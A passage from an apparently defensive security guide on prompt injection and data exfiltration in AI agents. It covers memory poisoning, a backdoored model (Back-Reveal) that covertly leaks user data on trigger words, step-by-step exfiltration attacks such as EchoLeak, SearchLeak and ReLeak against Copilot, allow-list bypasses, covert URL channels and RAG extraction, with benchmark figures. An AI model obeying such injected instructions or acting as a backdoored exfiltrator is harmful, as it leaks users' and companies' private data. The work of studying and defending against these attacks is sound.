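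The problem affects more than one product. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories that could influence them after the original text was gone. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) planted instructions in material that two agents read. The instructions got into memory in 73.7% of attempts on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code. Attacks in later sessions succeeded 55.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. These later rates presumably cover only cases where the memory was already poisoned, since 81.7% is higher than Claude Code's 66.9% injection rate. A defensive prompt often reduced the writes to memory but did little once a bad entry was there, which is a good reason to guard against bad writes in the first place.

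### Back-Reveal: a model trained to steal

An attacker who has tampered with the model doesn't need to plant any text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* introduced an attack of this kind, Back-Reveal, in April 2026. The attacker fine-tunes an open model to steal data when certain combinations of ordinary words appear, then publishes it as a specialist model for, say, dementia caregivers. Someone downloads it and connects it to a memory store and a search tool.

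When a user's question happens to contain the trigger words, the model uses the memory tool to retrieve stored details such as the user's name, location and contact information. It then encodes them and puts them in the URL of a web request that looks like a document search. The attacker's server records the data and sends back useful material, so the user gets a sensible answer.

The researchers trained three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and ran them in a sandbox with invented user data. When a question contained the trigger, the models made the memory call and then the outgoing request 94% to 99% of the time. With triggers of two or more words, they did so for at most 0.3% of ordinary questions, and their scores on a general benchmark fell by about 1%. Ordinary acceptance testing would probably miss these models.

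Filtering retrieved documents does not address this attack. A filter looks for hostile instructions in incoming text, but Back-Reveal's instructions are in the model's weights, and the data has already left by the time the server's reply arrives. The reply itself can be harmless, and about 99% of harmless replies passed both the ranking step and the injection filter, with either of two filters in use. The filters did stop most replies that openly asked the user for more details, but 81% to 87% got through when the attacker reworded them as hints. The paper's estimate that five turns of such hints could extract nearly eight of ten personal details is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes a cooperative user. If there is only a 50% chance at each turn that the user keeps cooperating and the trigger persists, the estimate drops to fewer than three details.

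Defences have to act on the outgoing request or on the choice of model. The embedding model needs to be chosen with the same care, because *Backdoor in the Loop* shows that an attacker can tamper with the retriever too.

### What to record for each entry point

A reviewer should write one record per entry point, specific enough that someone else could check it. This is how the record for the company assistant's mailbox might look, with illustrative settings:

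| What to record | Incoming mail |
|---|---|
| Who can write to it, and who checks | Anyone on the internet; only the spam filter checks |
| What the victim must do | Ask any question that makes the agent search mail |
| What gets the text into the model's input | A search that returns five chunks, up to twelve times per task |
| How the system labels it | As tool output |
| What the agent can do after reading it | Search all four private sources, use all five outgoing channels |
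| How long it lasts | Until someone deletes the message, or longer if the agent has saved any of it |
| How to remove it | Delete the message and its chunks in the index, then check chat history and saved files |

The record for each tool or model must also include its supplier, its exact version and the name of the person who approved it. The reviewer should save each tool's full description as the model receives it and compare that copy with the live version at every update.

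## Judging how often models obey injected instructions

Once hostile text is in the company assistant's input, the model may ignore or follow it. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists rates from 0% to 91% for the earlier 2026 model Claude Opus 5, depending on the attacker, the task and the safeguards.

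### One attack from start to finish

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested an attack that the company assistant could easily face. Their agent had two tools. One searched a company knowledge base containing a secret about a fictional Project Alpha, and the other fetched the text of web pages. The attack went like this:

1. A user asks the agent to summarise a blog post.
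2. The agent fetches the post, which is an ordinary article with extra instructions in white text on a white background. A person can't see them, but the agent reads them along with everything else.
3. Following the instructions, the agent looks up the secret in the knowledge base.
4. It writes the secret into a web address on the attacker's server.
5. It requests that address with the same tool it used to read the post, and the server logs the secret.

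The researchers wrote the hidden instructions using 89 templates, each in its original form and in 11 versions that reworded, translated or encoded it. This gave 1,068 attempts per model, each made once. The 28 models had no protection beyond their own training. The researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, so the results don't account for the chance that an agent would never find it.

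| Model | Parameters (billions) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Not given | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 685 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 8 | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not given | 0.0% |

Six of the 28 models never leaked the secret. Size did not predict resistance. The larger Qwen3 model leaked more often than the smaller one, and a Gemini model with 8 billion parameters leaked almost nothing.

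The low rates can make models look safer than they are. One model's rate of 0.1% was a single success in 1,068 attempts, and an attacker who knew which attempt had worked would start with that one. The averages also include heavily altered versions of the templates that few models could follow, so the plain templates succeeded more often than the table suggests. Some of the most successful templates had been public since 2023. A rate of zero can mean that a model was too weak to carry out the attack. Rall and colleagues don't report whether each model could complete the same steps for a legitimate user, and the models that scored zero include small ones such as Amazon's Nova Micro.

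Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a system built today would obey injected instructions. The attack still matters because any agent that can read private data and fetch a web page can go through the same five steps.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Rall and colleagues credit the low rates of OpenAI's models to training that ranks instructions by their source. This is plausible, but they did not compare models with and without that training, and Google's and Amazon's models also did well.

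OpenAI researchers described the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). To teach a model to put the developer first, the user second and tools last, the researchers build examples in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher one. An example might contain a user's request *u* and a retrieved document *d*, with an instruction *i* planted in the document. The target answer, *y*\*, is a good answer to *u* and *d* alone. In simplified form, training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

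*L* = −log π(*y*\* | *u*, *d* + *i*)

Here π is the probability that the model gives the target answer after reading the document with the planted instruction. *L* is small when π is high, so the model learns to answer as if the instruction weren't there.

A model trained only on conflicting instructions would learn to ignore instructions it should follow, so the training data also includes compatible ones, such as a user's request for a reply in Spanish when the developer has said nothing about language. Wallace and colleagues still found that their trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

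The difficult cases for the company assistant are legitimate instructions from outside. A customer might write, "Please send the renewal quote to our new finance address." Ignoring that sentence is a false alarm if the employee asked the assistant to handle the customer's requests, but following it causes a leak if the writer is an impostor. Ranking instructions by source cannot distinguish these cases, because both messages arrive through the same mailbox. Ranking also depends on the model recognising the source, and Ye and colleagues showed that how a text sounds can outweigh its label.

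### Filters that look for injected instructions

An injection classifier is a program, usually a smaller model, that checks text for hostile instructions before the agent acts on it. Developers train it on examples of both attacks and ordinary text. It scores each passage, and if the score is above a chosen threshold, the system can remove the passage, warn the agent or stop the task.

Anthropic runs such filters, which it calls prompt injection probes, on tool results in many of its products. Its automatic mode adds a classifier that checks the agent's outgoing tool calls and blocks any that look dangerous. This helps when an attacker words an instruction innocently enough to pass the first check, because the agent must still attempt the theft through a tool call, which the classifier can block.

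A filter with a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Suppose a filter catches 99% of hostile passages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one passage in 10,000 is hostile. Out of a million passages, 100 are hostile, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless passages, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Reviewers will soon stop reading the alarms carefully.

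Long tasks make the problem worse. The company assistant may run twelve searches that return five passages each, or 60 passages in total. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and these false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one during a harmless task is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. To keep that chance below 5%, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one passage in 1,200.

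Anthropic's injection results show how much its probes help but don't include a false-alarm rate. A company would have to use its own mail and documents to measure how often the probes interrupt legitimate work.

### AgentDojo and what it counts as success

An agent could achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every task. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore also measures usefulness. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a bank and a travel service. Its 97 user tasks include finding an appointment and paying a bill. The researchers paired these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests, and placed the malicious instructions in content that the agent reads while doing each task.

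The benchmark produces three scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Benign utility | The share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks |
| Utility under attack | The share of security tests in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful |
| Targeted attack success rate | The share of security tests in which the agent fully carries out the attacker's goal |

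Ordinary code decides whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the simulated environment, for example by checking whether a particular email went to the attacker's address. This is more reliable than using another model as the judge, but it counts an attack as a failure if the agent collects the private data and then gets the address wrong. Someone securing a real system should treat that run as a near miss.

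A filter that blocks injected instructions can also make an agent worse at ordinary work. With GPT-4o, an injection detector cut the attack success rate from about 58% to 8%. But it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only about 41% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 69%. Both the model and the detector are now old, and newer filters are probably better. A supplier who advertises a low attack success rate should still be able to say what share of ordinary tasks the agent completes with the filter on.

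### Results for models from 2026

The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people tried to hijack AI agents, then selected 1,804 entries that worked on several models. These attacks cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a computer screen, and their goals include stealing private data, destroying data and making payments. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

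| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their injection probes, but tested the other models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. For Fable 5.1, the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% in screen control, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, the category closest to the company assistant.

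These are very good results, and they reflect progress within the year. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in a screen-control test. Within 200 attempts, the attacker got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In Anthropic's September test of screen control, 0.07% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and the attacker got through in two of 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacker may have changed between the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

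Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. The second figure implies a failure in roughly three cases out of 100. This rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.1%, because the two companies used different tests. The difference between OpenAI's two figures is more useful, since a company assistant mostly faces indirect injection.

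All these figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, ten weeks after the card came out. Anyone choosing a model should check the card for the exact version they plan to use.

### What happens when attackers adapt

A fixed set of attacks shows how a model handles what people have already tried, but a determined attacker will study the defence and keep changing the attack until something works.

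In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), using attacks refined through automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The defences included special prompts, extra training and filters. The attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those original figures may have been accurate for the weaker attackers used in the earlier tests.

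The researchers gave their attackers a lot of time and computing power, and many of the defences were academic prototypes. But Anthropic's card shows the same effect in commercial models. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each one. Gray Swan later built a stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table shows results for models that reason before they answer.

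| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5's rate of obeying injected instructions rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because the attacker improved. It looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker but did worse than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one.

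The last two columns describe the same runs, but the probes look much more effective in one than in the other. For Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The attacker needed more attempts for each success, but 200 were usually enough.

The rates for Fable 5.1 also include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a separate safeguard against hacking flags a request. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger attacker's test without probes. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the safeguard may have diverted the most aggressive attacks and left Fable 5.1 with the easier ones. The company assistant's resistance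 would depend on which model answers each request.

Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive. The attacker trained on the same scenarios it was later tested on, while a real attacker usually can't see the target system and risks discovery with every attempt. The 56.87% therefore measures how vulnerable the defended system remains to someone with enough skill and practice, and shouldn't be read as a forecast for a normal deployment.

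### Is a low success rate good enough?

One view is that better training and filters can make the risk acceptable. Companies already accept email filters that miss some phishing messages, because the filters stop most of them and other controls limit the damage. The best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's tests of browser agents, with ten attempts in each of 110 test environments. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and none did with both the probes and the check on outgoing actions turned on. These safeguards run in products that people use, so an agent with this level of protection is evidently still useful enough to sell.

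However, the attacks in that test were first developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. They still worked on newer models without safeguards, but nobody had adapted them to get past the safeguards. As with the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code, the lack of successes doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero.

The opposing view is that a defence cannot protect valuable data if it works only most of the time. Willison has argued that stopping 95% of attacks would be a failing grade in web security, where attackers keep trying until they find one that works. The strongest support for this view is that the stronger attacker succeeded in at least 35 of 40 scenarios against every model in the table, even with the probes on.

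Scale also favours the attacker. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1% per email, that would produce one theft on average. The outcomes are not independent, because many of those inboxes may use the same model with the same safeguards. An email that fails once will probably fail nearly everywhere, while one that works may work hundreds of times. An attacker can also buy access to the same public model and practise in private, so the first malicious email a company receives may already have been tested.

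The disagreement is largely about how much harm a single successful attack could do. If the company assistant could reveal only the time of one meeting, a success rate of 0.1% would be easy to accept. But it can search the customer database, and improving the model later would not recover stolen records. For data like that, the second view is stronger. Training and filters can't be the database's only protection from a stranger's email, but they are still worth having. They stop careless attacks and force skilled attackers to make more attempts, which gives the company more chances to notice them.

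This means using published attack success rates to choose between models, but assuming the model will obey injected instructions when deciding what it may access. The most useful rates come from tests where the attacker adapts and gets many attempts, and where the model runs with the same safeguards the company will use. For decisions about access, the map of sources and channels is a better guide than these rates, together with limits that ordinary code enforces regardless of the model's output.

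## Closing the routes by which data leaves

An attacker who gets the model to obey still has to get the data out, and ordinary code can block that step whatever the model does. Blocking it is hard in practice. Researchers repeatedly broke the security of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, in 2025 and 2026, and its newer abilities gave them new ways to do so. The EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak attacks got past restrictions that Microsoft had already placed on outgoing data.

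### EchoLeak: theft by email

Aim Labs, now part of the security company Cato Networks, found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, in January 2025. As Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot searched their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. If the email was among the results, the attacker could obtain anything in the model's input, including the chat history and any internal documents Copilot had fetched.

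The attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask, so the researchers wrote one long email, expecting the search system to cut it into many chunks. Each part began as a guide to a different staff matter, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions. Because each chunk has its own vector, one email could match many unrelated questions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying" and reports that it worked for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

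Microsoft's injection classifier failed to stop the email because the researchers worded the instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.

Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter recognised only the usual link notation. A less common notation got through, and it also worked for images. That made the attack much worse, because a browser loads an image without the click that a link needs. The instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive information it could see into the image's web address.

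Another safeguard was Copilot's content security policy, which lists the domains the browser may load content from. The attacker's domain wasn't on the list, but several Microsoft domains were. On one of them, the researchers found a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address passed to it. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy permitted, and Teams then requested the attacker's address with the stolen data in it. A similar route through SharePoint worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

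The employee would have noticed very little. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that another instruction kept Copilot from citing the email, and that the leak looked like a broken image. They also report that Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and finished them in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia believes that no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack.

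The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

### What a scope violation is

Ravia calls the central problem an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, text from outside the company determined what happened to its internal documents.

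Besides suspicious wording, defenders can look for requests for information that isn't in the email itself. EchoLeak's email read like ordinary business correspondence but included such a request, which Ravia considers the main warning sign.

Employees sometimes want the assistant to do what an outsider's email asks, and this can mean looking up internal data. A check for scope violations would have to distinguish such a request from an attack, which requires knowing what the employee meant. Ranking instructions by source has the same problem. Stopping the answer from loading an image from an unknown server is much easier.

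### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine link

The security firm Varonis disclosed the SearchLeak attack in June 2026. It began with a link to a real Microsoft address, so a filter that checks a site's reputation would probably have let it through. The address contained a prompt, which Copilot Enterprise Search ran as soon as an employee clicked the link. According to *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), the attack could reach the employee's mail, calendar and any SharePoint or OneDrive files that Copilot had indexed. The demonstration stole only the subject line of an email, but subject lines often contain one-time login codes.

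The data again left in the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned any markup in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran. The content security policy didn't block the request either, because it permitted images from Bing. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address a visitor supplies, so it fetched the image from the attacker's address.

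Microsoft fixed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) on its own servers and found no evidence of misuse. It rated the flaw critical, but the numerical score was only 6.5 because the victim had to click a link, as The Next Web reported in *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. A company that ranks flaws by score alone would have put SearchLeak well below EchoLeak, although an attacker could have reached much the same data with either.

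Taler had already used the one-click method in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that Microsoft patched in January 2026. The link held only the opening prompt, and the attacker's server supplied the later commands. As the Cloud Security Alliance points out, nobody could tell from the opening prompt what data the attacker would take. Scanning links for suspicious prompts is therefore a weak substitute for controlling what data leaves the system.

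### ReLeak: images, saved files and code

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, a year after the same team's work on EchoLeak. Each began with an email that the employee didn't have to open. Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, followed its instructions and collected confidential data that the employee had permission to see. Microsoft's injection filters blocked none of the three attacks, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

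| Outgoing channel | How the data left | Catalogue number | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | The browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server | CVE-2026-124115 | November 15 |
| Saved Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file | Microsoft's background processing followed a link inside the file | CVE-2026-124132 | November 11 |
| Code interpreter | Code that Copilot ran sent the data straight to an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | September 17 |

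Saved files are the easiest of these channels to overlook, because saving a document to the company's own OneDrive looks like an internal action. Nobody had to open the file for the data to leave. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests the requests arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended. Monitoring only the conversation would have missed them.

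The code interpreter runs each Python program the model writes in a fresh virtual machine. Microsoft states in its documentation that these machines allow no inbound or outbound traffic. The researchers broke this isolation, so even a careful reviewer who relied on the documentation could have missed the interpreter as a route by which data leaves. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Customers can also give the interpreter to agents they build, but nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents.

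Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, so the image route stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. Cato knew of no affected customers. Its researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

That complaint is fair about images. In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had used code to block data theft through images, and that it responds to each report by looking for variants as well as the specific flaw. SearchLeak and ReLeak came later, and both used images and relayed data through Bing. Antipov describes the two Bing channels as similar, which suggests that the fix for SearchLeak left some way of relaying data through Bing. The files and the code interpreter instead show how new abilities create new channels.

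Cato's researchers also used AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can automate the same work, so defences that only block known tricks will become outdated faster than they used to.

### How much "no known misuse" tells a customer

None of these flaws has a known victim, but a customer might not notice a leak, because some leaks leave no trace on the customer's own network.

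ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, is the clearest example of data leaving through the provider's servers. An email with hidden instructions made the agent find personal details in a connected Gmail account and open an attacker's web address containing those details. OpenAI's servers made the request, so it didn't pass through the victim's browser or the employer's network. In a report quoted by The Record, the researchers called such attacks "nearly impossible to detect" for a business customer. ReLeak's file attack was similarly hard for customers to detect because Microsoft's servers sent the data. The company running the servers may have useful logs, so its statement that it found no misuse is stronger evidence than a customer's failure to find any.

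### Why an allow-list can fail

An allow-list names the domains that a system may contact and blocks the rest. This is safer than listing forbidden domains, because an attacker can register a new one in minutes. But the list controls only the first step of a request:

browser → trusted service → attacker's server

The browser checks the trusted service against its policy's list of allowed sites, but the policy doesn't apply to requests the service then makes itself. The trusted service was part of Teams in EchoLeak and Bing in SearchLeak.

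A trusted service can also leak data without forwarding it, if a stranger can collect what the service stores. The table lists four cases from Willison's archive *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*.

| Product | What the allow-list contained | How an attacker could collect the data |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman's email assistant | A Google domain, for images | Google Forms on that domain saved data from the image's address in the attacker's form |
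| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own API domain | The agent used the attacker's API key to upload files to the attacker's account |
| Salesforce's agent | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered it and read the server logs |
| Google's Antigravity coding tool | A public site that records web requests | The attacker created a page there and watched the requests come in |

The Claude Cowork case is especially difficult because an agent that depends on Anthropic's models has to connect to Anthropic. The domain was legitimate, but the account belonged to the attacker, and filtering by domain can't separate the attacker's account from the company's. A proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through, could do so by accepting only the company's own API key.

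Anyone approving a domain should find out whether any service on it fetches URLs that visitors supply, as Taler advises after SearchLeak. They must also check whether strangers can create accounts, forms or pages there, who owns the domain, and when its registration expires. Allowing one exact host or page is safer than allowing every service under a large company's name. Even so, Willison calls it "a tricky proposition" to find domains that an attacker can't possibly use to steal data.

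### Listing every channel

The map of the company assistant had five outgoing channels. Each one needs a closer look because, as Copilot's history shows, other software may make a request that the assistant itself never makes.

Microsoft also warns of covert channels, in which an attacker learns something from a side effect. For example, an attacker who can see whether the agent used a certain tool learns one bit of information.

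Link previews in chat programs create another channel. Producing a preview sends the same kind of request as clicking the link, so an agent that answers through Slack or Telegram can leak data as soon as its reply appears. PromptArmor, a security company, found that the open-source assistant OpenClaw was exposed to this leak by default when people used it through Telegram.

For each channel, a reviewer should write down which machine sends the request, when it does so and what could block it. The company assistant's list might look like this:

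| Channel | What may send a request | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The chat program, to make a link preview | Turn previews off |
| Images in the answer | The browser, while the answer is still arriving | Load no outside images |
| Links in the answer | The browser, after a click | Remove links to outside sites |
| Web requests | The company's server or the AI supplier's | Block all |
| Saved files | Services that scan, index or preview documents | Remove outside links and images before saving |
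| Outgoing mail | The mail server, and later the recipient's mail program | Send plain text, only after a person approves the text and recipients |
| Code, if anyone adds an interpreter | The machine that runs the code | Allow no network access |

SearchLeak succeeded because Microsoft cleaned the answer after the browser had begun to display it. The company assistant therefore has to clean each piece of text before the browser receives it, even if this slows answers a little.

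A cleaning step can also misread unusual notation, as Copilot's link filter did. It is safer to convert the answer to plain text and then add back the few kinds of formatting that employees need. Any notation the developers don't know about then appears as plain text and loads nothing.

### Blocking by default

These rules have to be enforced outside the model, at a point that all traffic must pass through. In Microsoft's Azure sandboxes for agents, a proxy blocks outgoing traffic to any host that a developer hasn't named (InfoQ, 2026). An injected instruction can make the agent attempt a request, but it can't change the proxy's list of allowed hosts.

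Each exception should be narrow and have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. If the assistant needs exchange rates, for instance, a developer can write a tool that accepts only a pair of currency codes and builds the web address itself, rather than let the model write any address on the exchange-rate site. The model then has no free text field in which to put a customer's record.

A company should also test its sandbox by running a program inside it that tries to contact a server the company controls, and repeat the test after each major update. When the test involves saved files, the tester should wait well beyond the eight minutes seen in ReLeak before concluding that no data left.

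A company that buys a hosted assistant has less control, because requests between the supplier's servers don't pass through the company's own proxy. It should ask the supplier which background services open links or load images, and get the answer in writing. It can also reduce what a leak would expose. Microsoft lets customers put sensitivity labels on files and stop Copilot from summarising the labelled ones. This would have limited the damage from a flaw like EchoLeak if the customer had labelled the right files.

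### Checking the whole address

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an approach that avoids some of the problems with domain lists. OpenAI's agents automatically load only addresses that have already appeared on the public web. Stan Ventures explains that the list of these addresses comes from a separate index of public pages, which doesn't draw on user conversations.

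Suppose a hostile email makes an agent add a customer's discount to the end of a web address. The site may be well known, but nobody has published that exact address, so it isn't in the index. The check can therefore catch data relayed through a trusted domain, which a domain allow-list would miss. For unverified addresses, OpenAI either shows the user what information would leave and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way.

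The main gap is that the choice between public addresses can itself carry information. An attacker could publish ten pages, one for each digit, and wait for them to enter the index. An agent that opened six of them in a certain order would have revealed a six-digit login code. In general, *n* visits with a free choice among *k* pages each time can carry

*n* × log₂ *k* bits.

Six visits among ten pages can leak about 20 bits, which is enough for the code but far too little for a customer database. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. The attacker would then need ten different pages for each position in the code, or 60 in total, which is more work but still possible. Embrace The Red also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave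 it out of a new product.

Anthropic similarly limits which addresses Claude's page-fetching tool can open, but Willison points out a weakness. The tool can open addresses the user supplied, and many applications paste emails or documents into the user's message, so an address from a hostile email can count as user-supplied. Anthropic recommends using the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data, and lets developers restrict it to chosen domains.

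The letter-by-letter attack on Claude in July 2026 used the same gap as the ten numbered pages, and it also revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links found in fetched pages. As a result, Claude can no longer use this tool to browse a website from link to link.

### What stricter limits cost users

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a much stricter setting that limits what ChatGPT can do. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. Search results may be out of date or missing. Agent Mode and Deep Research stop working, and ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, although users can still upload them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*.

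In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, OpenAI warned that even with Lockdown Mode on, data might still leave through connected apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques. OpenAI also considers the mode unnecessary for most users. That is reasonable for everyday tasks such as planning a holiday, but an assistant connected to a customer database is closer to the cases OpenAI built the mode for.

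Microsoft relies partly on human approval where it can't block an action. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, for example, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that this makes the product less convenient. Its *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* also lists delays, greater complexity and legitimate actions blocked by mistake as drawbacks of layered defences.

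An approval step protects data only if the person can see what they are approving. The security company Checkmarx has demonstrated an attack, Lies-in-the-Loop, that gets past approval steps meant to keep agents from running harmful code. An approval screen should therefore show the recipients, attachments and full web address, taken from the tool call rather than the model's description of it. People will also get into the habit of clicking yes if they receive too many requests.

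By default, Google restricts Antigravity's browser tool to an allow-list, which included the request-logging site. In November 2025, Willison noted that Google paid no rewards for reports of data theft through the browser agent because it listed the problem as a known issue it was working to fix. Google had also told a researcher that a leak through images was intended behaviour. These statements are a year old, so it is worth checking the current allow-list before connecting Antigravity to private code.

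Most of these restrictions would interfere very little with the company assistant's work. Preparing for a customer call requires internal searches and one email, but no live web pages, outside images or links to unknown sites. Employees who need web research can use a separate assistant that has no access to the four private sources. They would have to copy public findings across by hand, and the company would have to accept that inconvenience to keep its customer database away from the open web.

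## Limiting what a user can extract through ordinary questions

Blocking every route to an outside server doesn't stop users from collecting private data from the answers they receive. A salesperson about to join a competitor can use a valid account to ask the company assistant a few hundred reasonable questions, save the answers and leave with most of the price list.

### Copying permitted records and reaching forbidden ones

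Checking a user's permissions before retrieval prevents an employee from getting the assistant to reveal salaries they have no right to see. It doesn't prevent a salesperson from collecting every price, because they have a right to look up each one. The harm in that case comes from having all the prices at once.

In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided three collections into records for Normal, Plus and Pro members. The server removed anything above the account's level before the agent saw it. They tried to copy the collections using accounts at each level. The attack recovered nothing above an account's level, but on average it recovered 69% of the permitted records.

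Many tools may have no such filter. Zang and colleagues used a language model to review the public documentation of 4,626 tools that give agents access to data, and 56% described no permissions finer than access to the whole tool. They also reviewed the code of 735 plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents, and 76% enforced no finer permissions. Some of these tools may rely on controls in the database behind them, so the figures probably overstate the problem. A reviewer should still check permissions first, because limiting the number of questions doesn't help when a single question can reveal a colleague's salary.

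### From repeating text to choosing the next question

In 2024 Shenglai Zeng and colleagues showed that a user could get private text out of a plain RAG system with a two-part question. One part determined what the retriever found, and the other told the model to repeat it. Zhenting Qi and colleagues tested the same weakness across more RAG configurations that year.

A fixed list of such questions soon brings back the same passages, so later attacks used each answer to choose the next question. RAG-Thief, which Jiang and colleagues published in late 2024, writes text that might come just before or after a passage it already has, then searches with that text to find the neighbouring passages. Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues (2024), in *Pirates of the RAG*, instead keep a list of topics and give each one a relevance score *r*. After every answer, they update the scores:

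- A new topic starts with the highest score currently on the list.
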